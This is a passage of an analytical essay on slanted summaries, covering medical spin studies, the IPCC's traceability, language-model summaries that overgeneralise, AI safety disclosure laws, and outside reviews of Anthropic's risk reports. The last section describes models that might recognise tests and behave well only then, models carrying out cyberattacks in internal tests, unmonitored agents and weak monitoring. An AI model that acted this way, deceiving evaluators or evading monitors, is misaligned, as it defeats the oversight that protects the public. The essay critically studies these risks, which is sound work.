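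*Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* covers 93 heart trials whose primary outcome was not statistically significant. Spin appeared in 57% of the abstracts and 67% of the main texts. The figure for main texts may be higher because they had more sections in which spin could appear. An editor who checked only that each abstract agreed with its paper would have passed many slanted abstracts, because the papers were slanted too. To catch them, the editor would have had to check the results themselves and the outcome that the researchers had named in advance.

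### Tracing the climate panel's conclusions

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate science for governments in reports with layers of summary much like those of a nuclear safety case. Its 2007 assessment ran to almost 3,000 pages, and a finding about one region could pass from a chapter into five successive summaries. The last was a table of 32 statements, four for each of eight regions, in a summary for policymakers.

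In January 2010 the press reported that the chapters wrongly claimed that the Himalayan glaciers would melt by 2035 and that 55% of the Netherlands lies below sea level. The Dutch parliament asked for an investigation. In *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010), the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL) traced all 32 statements to the chapters and, in many cases, to the scientific papers. Because PBL had supplied the text with the error about the Netherlands and some of its staff had written for the IPCC, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences supervised the work.

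Neither of the errors reported in the press had reached the 32 statements. PBL found one further serious error in the chapters, which misreported a projected 50–60% fall in extreme winds over African fishing grounds as a 50–60% fall in the fishery's productivity. That error had not reached the summaries either. PBL thought errors seldom reached them because governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

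One of the 32 statements contained a minor error. It said that climate change would expose between 75 and 250 million people in Africa to increased water stress by 2020, but the corrected range was 90 to 220 million. The original range came from adding up all the low figures and all the high figures for the different parts of Africa, which gives too wide a range unless every part reaches its extreme together. The summary therefore expressed less certainty than the evidence allowed, whereas faulty summaries usually express too much.

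The larger problem was traceability. PBL could not sufficiently trace seven of the 32 statements, or 22%. Four of them show how the wording and the evidence had come apart:

| What the chapter or its sources contained | What the summary stated |
|---|---|
| A fall in cereal yields in Morocco in dry years | A fall of up to 50% in yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries |
| Costs of adapting to sea-level rise of 0 to 156% of GDP, depending on the country | Costs of 5 to 10% of GDP for Africa |
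| Losses of up to 60% of plant species | Losses of up to 60% of species in some European mountain areas |
| Evidence on cattle in Bolivia and Argentina | Falling livestock productivity in Latin America |

For six of the seven, PBL complained that the chapter did not explain the authors' reasoning. In safety case terms, the chapter gave the claim and some evidence but not the argument. IPCC guidance had asked authors for a "traceable account" of how they had judged uncertainty, but PBL had the impression that they had never fully followed it. When PBL wrote to the authors, many could reconstruct their reasoning, and PBL became more confident in the statements. So most of these statements were probably defensible, but a policymaker who could not write to the authors had no way to know that.

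The 50% figure for African farming had more serious problems. It ultimately rested on a document that PBL could not find, and the authors added it after the last draft sent to expert reviewers. It then appeared in every layer of summary, up to the most widely read table in the assessment.

PBL also found a slant towards bad news. For Australia and New Zealand, the chapter listed six key risks and four key benefits of climate change, but the table gave many risks and one benefit. Several statements gave only the top of an uncertainty range. The authors told PBL they had chosen the findings most relevant to policy. PBL accepted this as a sensible way to present risks but said readers needed to be told about it.

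In its press release responding to PBL's review, the IPCC (2010) slightly overstated the result by saying that the review had "confirmed" the panel's most important conclusions. PBL had written that its findings "do not contradict" the main conclusions and had stressed that it was not redoing the assessment.

The summary of the IPCC's sixth assessment lists, in curly brackets, the chapter sections that support each key finding. Readers can go straight to those sections, but they must then work out which of the papers discussed there mainly supports the finding. PBL examined only the 2007 assessment, so its figures cannot show whether these references have made later summaries more accurate. Such references would not have let readers verify the statement about African farming, because the chapter's sources led back to a missing document. For the six statements with unexplained reasoning, a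 reference would have helped only if the section it led to had contained the explanation.

### What slanted summaries do to readers

*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), by Boutron and colleagues, describes a randomised trial with 300 clinicians. Half read the original abstract of a cancer trial whose primary outcome was not significant and whose conclusion had spin. The other half read a version that the researchers had rewritten without the spin. On a scale from 0 to 10, the clinicians who read the originals rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate.

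As a group, those who read the slanted versions had a better opinion of the treatment, even though they rated the trials as less rigorous, by 0.59 points. They were also more interested in reading the full paper.

A similar trial in Japan had a different result. Shinohara and colleagues gave 567 primary care doctors an abstract with or without an overstated conclusion. The doctors who saw the overstatement did not rate the treatment as significantly more beneficial, and they rated the conclusion as less valid, by 0.97 points out of 10. But where the original abstract failed to report the primary outcome properly, Shinohara and colleagues had added it a few lines above the conclusion, so an attentive doctor could see that the results did not support the conclusion. This is a plausible reason for the different result, though the trials also differed in other ways, including the country and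 the kind of doctor.

Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the Japanese data in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*. They found that 127 of the 286 doctors who read an overstated conclusion were misled, meaning that they rated its validity at 5 or more out of 10, a rough cut-off based on the average score. The odds of a sound judgement fell by about a third with each decade since graduation, and having attended a workshop on evidence-based medicine made no clear difference. Doctors who had led clinical research had about three times the odds of judging an overstated conclusion correctly, but part of this advantage came from general suspicion, since they judged only 50% of sound abstracts correctly, against 60% for the other doctors.

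Tsujimoto and colleagues make an error of the type they study. In a summary of their findings, they write that doctors with long experience judged the abstracts "more properly", but their tables and abstract show the opposite.

Spin may matter most when the evidence is weak. Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022), in *The influence of the statistical significance of results and spin*, wrote four versions of an abstract for an imaginary trial, varying whether the result was statistically significant and whether the abstract contained spin. Spin changed readers' perceptions when the result was not significant, but had no apparent effect when it was. This is a concern for safety summaries because approvers most need an accurate summary when the evidence is doubtful.

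People without medical training seem easier to sway than clinicians. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, tested news stories about drug studies on patients and their carers. For stories about large randomised trials, the average score for the treatment's benefit was 7.2 with spin and 4.9 without. The gap was 1.7 points for laboratory studies and 1.8 for early trials in people. All three gaps are more than twice the effect on clinicians in the cancer trial, although news stories differ too much from abstracts for a strict comparison.

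### Warnings and silence

Authors often try to balance a confident summary with a general caution, but two trials suggest that this has little effect. In *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, 150 readers saw an abstract with a section on the limitations of the research, and another 150 saw it without that section. Average confidence in the results was 4.4 out of 10 with the section and 4.6 without it, a difference well within chance. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure and Boutron found no evidence that general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions changed greatly when they were told its funding source or its authors' conflicts of interest.

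These two results don't show that warnings are useless, since readers may already have been cautious. Together with the Japanese trial, they suggest that one specific contrary result beside the claim helps readers more than a paragraph of general caveats. A captain would probably learn more about the lifeboat brake from "it slipped in two of 60 runs" than from "all trials have limitations".

Readers must also judge what a summary omits. In economists' models of disclosure, buyers assume the worst of a seller who stays silent. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and another player then guessed it. The informed player earned more when the guess was high, and the guesser earned more when it was accurate. Informed players revealed high numbers and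 tended to withhold low ones, but many guessers still guessed too high when they heard nothing. They became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing.

Unlike most readers of a system card, the guessers knew there was something to reveal, but they still needed repeated feedback to learn. An official who approves a few safety cases in a career, and rarely finds out what the authors left out, gets almost no such feedback.

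### Summaries written by language models

ONR now expects operators to disclose where they used AI to draft a safety case, and shortening a long technical file is an obvious use for a language model. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested how well language model summaries keep to the scope of the original. They collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical papers.

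The researchers looked for three signs that a summary's conclusion was broader than the original's. The model might drop the limit on who or what the finding applied to, change the past tense to the present, or turn a finding into a recommendation. One original reported that a vein procedure "was safe" in a particular group of patients, and the model DeepSeek wrote that it "is a safe and effective treatment option". Another original reported that certain weekly doses of a diabetes drug had worked better than a placebo in young people over 26 weeks. The model LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug effective and safe for them without mentioning the doses or the 26 weeks.

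Of 100 original medical abstracts, 20% contained a broad conclusion by this measure. The table gives the share of their summaries that contained one, both when the model was simply asked for a summary and when it was told not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
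| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries broader for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee do not know why. Like the instructions to medical authors, the request did not remove the need to check the summaries.

They also compared three of the models with specialists who summarise papers for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The specialists' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the papers, while the models' were much broader. Other human writers might do worse, because these specialists were experts writing for experts and a press officer, for example, has more reason to exaggerate.

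Peters and Chin-Yee counted a change from past to present tense as a broader conclusion, although a study that found coffee did not increase extra heartbeats may justify saying "coffee does not increase extra heartbeats". They measured departures from the source and did not judge which ones the evidence could support. They also describe LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a broad conclusion, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The actual rate rose from 20% to 89%, about four and a half times. Their statement that the models were "nearly five times more likely" than the specialists to generalise broadly also treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of rates.

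The models are also old. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest of them in March 2025, and developers have since replaced them several times. Rates did not change steadily from one model to the next, so today's are hard to estimate. ChatGPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 Turbo, but the later ChatGPT-4.5 did better than both, with 41% on the plain request. The method is still useful, because anyone who drafts summaries with a current model can run the same comparison on it.

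### How far the results apply to safety cases

None of these experiments tested engineers, inspectors or managers reading a safety case, so any conclusion about safety cases depends on how similar the documents and readers are to those studied. Even in medicine, tests on readers were rare for a long time. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a review of 35 reports on spin, found only two that examined its effect on readers.

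The finding about mismatched numbers probably applies best to safety case reports. Medical authors made those errors while condensing a paper of a few pages into a paragraph, for journals with full-time editors. Someone writing a safety case report has to condense a much larger body of evidence, which may change while the report is in draft. Safety case writers are unlikely to copy figures more accurately than the medical authors did, unless somebody checks the figures.

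The rates of spin found in medical trials are harder to apply to safety cases. Researchers can identify spin in a trial report because the investigators named the primary outcome in advance. A safety case rarely has one decisive result, so anyone measuring slant in its summary must first decide which results belonged there. Motives also differ. A medical researcher may lose some prestige if a treatment fails, but a company may be unable to sell its product if its safety case fails. The IPCC's authors had reason to emphasise dangers, whereas a company seeking approval has reason to play them down, so PBL's findings are a poor guide to the direction of slant in a safety case. They are better evidence that authors can lose the reasoning behind a claim even without a commercial motive.

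Drug approval is the closest parallel to safety cases in this research, because a drug company has to satisfy a regulator. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* cites Roest and colleagues, who compared published articles on antidepressants for anxiety with the US Food and Drug Administration's own reviews. Three of 16 trials without a positive result had spin in the published article, but the agency had made its own assessment and judged all three questionable or negative. Doctors who read only the articles had less protection from the spin, and their position is closer to that of the public reading a system card.

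The readers in the experiments also had little at stake. The Japanese doctors typically spent under three minutes on an abstract, and no patient depended on their answers. An official who is legally accountable for a ship or a reactor should read more carefully and can ask questions, but the Nimrod team was accountable and still did not read its reports.

Researchers could run a direct test by giving two groups of approvers the same safety case report with different executive summaries, one of which left out the two brake failures, and comparing their decisions. If the approvers' ratings varied as much as those of the clinicians in the cancer trial, the researchers would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.71 points. Few industries have 500 people who approve safety cases, so researchers would probably have to recruit from several industries or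 use trainees.

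## What the law requires of AI safety summaries

Rules in the European Union, California and New York call for large AI developers to publish safety summaries, but none of them requires a published claim to cite its evidence. Clause 10.3.2 does require this for British defence equipment. A reader who doubts an AI developer's summary also has no legal right to see the documents behind it. In the European Union, a regulator receives a much fuller report, while California and New York rely mainly on a ban on misleading statements.

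The EU's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet these obligations. Companies may refuse to sign the Code and show that they comply with the Act by other means, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

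California's SB 53, reprinted by the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the reporting duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Both statutes deal with "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Neither would usually cover a misleading claim about how often a model invents facts.

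| Question | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the public get? | A summary of the developer's report, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Same as California |
| What fuller document must the developer submit? | The Model Report | None for released models | None for released models |
| Who sees it? | The EU's AI Office | No one | No one |
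| What may the developer remove from the public version? | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, and details affecting cybersecurity, public safety, national security or compliance with other laws | Same as California |
| Must it explain removals? | No | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Same as California |
| What must it keep? | Descriptions of tests and results, for at least 10 years after release | The redacted information, for five years | Same as California |
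| What is the penalty for a misleading summary? | None in the Code itself | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |

### The full report in Europe

Before a signatory of the Code puts a model on the market, it writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The text of the chapter in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists what the report must contain, including:

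- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold
- all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with an account of how the developer ran and scored the tests
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the limitations of the safeguards, and any available reports from outside evaluators

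This is close to a safety case report, with claims, an argument and a good deal of evidence. But the Code does not require the justification to link its sentences to particular results. An official could receive every relevant result and still have to work out which claim each one supports, as readers of military air safety cases once did.

Suppose a developer puts 300 dangerous requests to a model, and it gives usable instructions in four cases. The developer's public summary states, "The model refused dangerous requests in testing." The four failures are relevant results and belong in the Model Report, so an official who compared the two documents would see that the summary had left them out. The random samples would probably not reveal the failures, because five samples drawn from the 300 have only about a 6.5% chance of including any of the four. The AI Office can ask for more samples,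 but the total number of failures is more useful in this case.

The AI Office should normally have the report by the time the model goes on sale. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may take up to 15 more business days, as long as it submits an interim report. The interim report must include the justification but can leave out the test results. The regulator could therefore have the justification without the test results for about three weeks while the public is already using the model.

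The Code has better rules for changes. A developer must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification, such as a serious incident or a discovery that its tests were unreliable. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and record what changed and why. This is a form of upward tracing, but it connects new evidence to the justification as a whole, not to each sentence that depends on that evidence.

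The public version can be much less detailed. Under Measure 10.2, it includes "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The developer has to publish it, and updates to it, only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer does not have to publish one for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. A developer could therefore comply with the Code by giving officials a full report and publishing nothing. Measure 10.2 does not require the AI Office to check that a published summary matches the report.

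### Summaries without a full report

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model or substantially modified version. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps taken under the developer's published safety framework. A system card can serve as the report. The law sets no minimum level of detail for the summaries, so a few sentences on each assessment might be enough.

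The developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months, but does not have to send any full assessment. In California the developer may set a different reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states use an existing financial-regulation platform to share confidential safety reports. More officials could then read about the risks of internal use, but still only in summaries.

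New York's legislature copied much of California's SB 53, and at least one cross-reference seems to be wrong as a result. The amended text published by the New York State Senate exempts reports on internal use made under section 1421 from the state's public records law, but the duty to submit those reports is in section 1422. In California's law, the equivalent duty is in the section on which New York based section 1421, so the drafters probably moved the duty without correcting the reference, though their intention is clear enough.

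Lawmakers in both states had considered going further by giving officials access to developers' unredacted safety protocols. California's SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have given the Attorney General this access, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The first version of the RAISE Act would have given it to New York's Attorney General and homeland security agency, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amendments removed that provision. A protocol describes how a developer plans to manage risk, so officials would not have learned the test results from the protocol alone.

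SB 53 protects some employees who can see the evidence. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law to the Attorney General on reasonable grounds. Large developers must also let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company. An engineer who knew about the four failures could therefore report a misleading summary. The RAISE Act contains no equivalent protection, but New York's regulator may consider further publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It could probably use this power to require references to evidence without a new statute.

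### Redactions and omissions

Both states require a developer that redacts a published document to describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. Readers then at least know that something is missing. The EU Code does not require the developer to explain removals to the public, but the AI Office receives the Model Report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions.

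The states' rule applies only to information that was in the document. If the developer writes "The model gave usable instructions in four of 300 cases" and blacks out the sentence, it must describe and justify the redaction and keep the sentence for five years. If it never writes the sentence, it avoids these requirements, and the summary won't show that anything was left out.

The five-year rule likewise covers only the redacted information, and neither statute contains a general duty to keep the logs and test results behind a summary. The Code requires developers to keep detailed descriptions of their tests, along with the results, for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market. This duty does not expressly cover every transcript, so an investigator might learn that the model failed four times but be unable to see what it wrote.

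### Proving that a summary misleads

Under both state laws, a frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not make such statements about how they follow their own safety frameworks. These prohibitions could cover many of the overstatements described earlier, including sentences that are literally true. For example, "The model refused dangerous requests in testing" could mislead even though it is true of 296 requests.

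The ban does not apply to a statement that was both reasonable in the circumstances and made by the developer in good faith. An author who worked from a slide that omitted the four failures might honestly believe the sentence, and the dispute would be about whether it was reasonable not to check the results. Neither statute specifies how much checking is enough. A trace link would help by showing which results the author relied on, which could protect a careful author or reveal that an author was careless.

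The ban may also encourage vagueness. "The model refused all 300 requests" is much easier to disprove than "The model performed well in our safety tests." Since many readers do not assume the worst when information is missing, a developer worried about penalties might publish less precise claims, which would be harder to prove misleading and harder to trace to the evidence.

Neither statute expressly requires a developer to correct a published summary when later evidence undermines it. The developer has to publish a new report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Until then, a statement that was reasonable when made can stay on the website even after the test behind it turns out to be faulty.

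A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to face one, and a $3 million penalty is about 0.6%. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clauses name only large ones. In California only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and the RAISE Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. A reader who notices a misleading sentence can complain to the state but cannot use either Act to obtain the evidence behind it.

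### Where the laws stand in late 2026

The EU's obligations have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later and include requesting information, accessing models and recalling them. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025).

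The RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for large developers to register with the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed its amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration opened in November and that Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027. The Attorney General announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The statute requires the filing to identify only the company, its owners, its offices and its contacts, so registration does not itself entitle New York to any safety evidence, though the regulator may ask for more.

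Federal law could override the state laws. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The White House has proposed a national framework for AI policy, but AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) listed it in July as not enacted, and a proposal cannot override state law. Both states may let developers follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's rule, but this option does not extend to the published summaries.

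### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By the same day, the companies are to announce how they will introduce controls that, among other things, stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards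 for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

None of the reported commitments mentions comparing a company's public statements with its internal evidence. An auditor hired to monitor model safety might make that comparison, but could also do that job by testing the controls without opening the system card. The commitments also do not include publishing the auditor's findings. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which signed off the work without reading the reports. The terms of each auditor's contract will therefore matter more than when the auditor is appointed.

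### Light rules and strict ones

Developers have good security and commercial reasons not to publish everything. California's legislature accepted the security argument when it kept reports on incidents and internal use out of public records, finding that they could contain information that threatened public safety.

Lawmakers have also worried about the burden on developers. Hochul objected that the original RAISE Act would impose "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough. Vague duties can be expensive, because a company that doesn't know what the regulator wants may document everything. The amendments brought the act close to California's SB 53, whose findings warn against burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The EU Code lets smaller signatories write less detailed reports.

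The main reason for stricter rules is the two legislatures' finding that voluntary reporting was not consistent and sufficient across all developers. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who led the bill in the Senate, accuses large technology companies of putting profit ahead of safety, and the announcement says that the bill's opponents spent millions trying to kill or weaken it. As the bill's sponsor, Gounardes is not a reliable source on his opponents' motives, but the case for stricter rules does not depend on them. If developers choose their own level of detail, readers cannot easily compare their reports, even when every developer is honest.

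Secrecy is a strong reason not to publish dangerous prompts online, and a weaker reason not to show them to a regulator bound by confidentiality, although each extra copy could be stolen. It is not a reason for a developer to avoid recording, in its own files, which test supports which published sentence. The burden of making and maintaining those links is a more serious objection, but it is hard to assess while no law requires them.

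Regulators would also need staff to follow the links. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, even though they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). An office of that size could check a few sentences in each system card if the developer supplied the references, but it would struggle to find the evidence itself.

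## What outside reviewers found behind AI developers' published summaries

The laws in Europe, California and New York give the public no right to see the files behind a system card, but some developers have shown parts of those files to outside reviewers. Much of what the public knows about the reviewers' findings comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American organisation that tests AI models and examines developers' arguments about risk. Since October 2025, METR has published a series of reviews of risk reports from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, often after reading material that Anthropic kept out of the public versions.

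Critical reviews rarely show that the developer lied. A summary that claims more than its evidence supports may still turn out to be true, and readers who cannot see the evidence cannot tell whether the summary matches it. METR found one plain factual error, a miscount in a staff survey. More often, it believed Anthropic's conclusion but did not think the report had established it.

### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

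Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The summary of its findings takes up about four pages.

The misalignment section is mainly about Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable model that Anthropic calls Model 2. Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 heavily, but the company had not released it, so outsiders could not test it themselves.

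In February Anthropic rated the risk "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, three of which had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The company had also told Congress in a letter that such incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as "evidence of misaligned goals". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic later walked the letter back, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed it could have handled the matter better. A misconfiguration may explain how a model reached somebody else's computers, but not why it attacked them. Someone who read only the letter would not have expected the risk rating to rise.

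Anthropic's argument about misalignment has eight main claims, paraphrased here:

| | Subject of the claim | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models have a strong ability to act covertly | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low |
| 3 | Unknown, severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts | Low |
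| 5 | Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6 | Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | Anthropic's analysis of possible threats is sufficient | Yes |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose | Low |

Anthropic has only modest confidence in claim 6, so the case for low risk depends heavily on claim 3. The safeguards might well fail if the model were pervasively misaligned, so the risk is low only if such misalignment is unlikely or a misaligned model could do little harm.

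Anthropic's overall verdict on claim 3 is that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", which is stronger than the conclusion it draws from any of its four lines of evidence. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of how the models behave, each make such misalignment "unlikely". Its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial and its analysis of how it trained these models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

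Combining several lines of evidence can be legitimate. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that a model is sound or misaligned, and each line of evidence is three times as likely to appear if the model is sound. If the four lines are independent, the odds that it is sound become 81 to 1, and the probability of misalignment falls to about 1.2%. But if one flaw could produce all four results, they count as a single line, and the probability of misalignment is 25%. One possible flaw of this kind, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test could pass the latest assessment, and earlier models could have built up a good record in the same way.

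Anthropic also included Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model may catch mistakes in a long document, but its approval is poor evidence on this question, since a misaligned model would have a reason to approve.

Some counter-evidence appears far from the claims it affects. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz highlights several disclosures from section 5.2. One is an instance in which unrestricted agents ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Another is that training had put grading pressure on the models' written reasoning. Rewarding reasoning that looks good makes it weaker evidence of what the model is actually doing. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both facts. But the disclosure about unmonitored agents bears directly on claim 5 in section 2, and someone who reads only the argument there needs a link to find it.

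Press coverage adds another layer of summary. SiliconANGLE describes the report's Threat Model 1 as covering catastrophes such as biological weapons, and Threat Model 2 as covering smaller hazards, such as a model tampering with an organisation's systems. In the report, Threat Model 1 is misalignment, and the harm at issue is catastrophic, so the article's description was false. Anthropic did not cause the error, and checking the table of contents would have been enough to correct it.

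### What METR concluded in October

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on this argument on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

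The disagreement is about why the risk is low, which determines how long that conclusion will hold. If training has made the models trustworthy, the conclusion might carry over to the next model, but if the models are not yet able to do enough harm, it is in doubt again with each more capable model. Anthropic already had two successors to Mythos 5 when it published the report.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which weakens every clean result in the report. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned before testing, and that a sound model always passes. If the tests would catch 95% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If they would catch only half, a pass lowers it to about 5%. "Our tests found no severe misalignment" is true in both cases, so a reader also needs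 to know how sensitive the tests are. That is hard to measure without a supply of misaligned models to try them on.

The internal version of the report contained examples that were redacted from the public version. After reading them, the METR reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redactions therefore gave the public too favourable a view of the monitoring, and readers could not have discovered this from the published text because it left out the examples that showed it. Anthropic may not have intended this. Examples of what a monitoring system misses could help someone evade it, so there may have been a sound reason to withhold them.

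METR's review, which Jurkovic and colleagues call "relatively lightweight," was based solely on Anthropic's internal report. The reviewers could see where the public version differed from the internal one, but they could not have known if Anthropic's staff had left an example out of both. They did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic announced for independent evaluators after engaging METR.

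The terms of the engagement also allowed Anthropic to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but it did neither. Anthropic gave feedback on a draft, and METR made minor changes to wording and method in response without changing any of its conclusions. This is reassuring about this review but less so about the arrangement in general, because a developer with a veto can let mild criticism through and block the rest.

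### The survey with a missing answer

METR's reviews of earlier Anthropic reports raised similar objections. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, concluded that misaligned actions by the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. For their *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's reviewers had redacted and unredacted drafts, Anthropic's internal review, written answers to their questions, and interviews. This was considerably more material than their colleagues had for the misalignment review a year later.

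The pilot report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but Anthropic argued that its assessment also applied to future models within a stated scope. Claims about models that do not exist yet could easily be overstated, but stating the scope makes this one easier to check because readers can ask whether a new model falls within it.

The next report, on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, came out in February 2026. METR (2026) received a version with five passages missing from the public one. METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, the same weakness that had concerned Jurkovic and colleagues in October.

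In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people inside the company used the model. One person did not answer one question, and Anthropic's summary of the results counted the missing answer as a negative.

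This statement was false, though the error was small, and anyone who compared the summary with the survey answers would have noticed it immediately. If a survey asks 20 people whether a model could replace a researcher, and 19 answer no while one leaves the question blank, it is true that nobody answered yes but false that all 20 answered no. The difference matters more in a small survey about an unlikely danger, where a single yes would be important and the person who left the blank might have given it.

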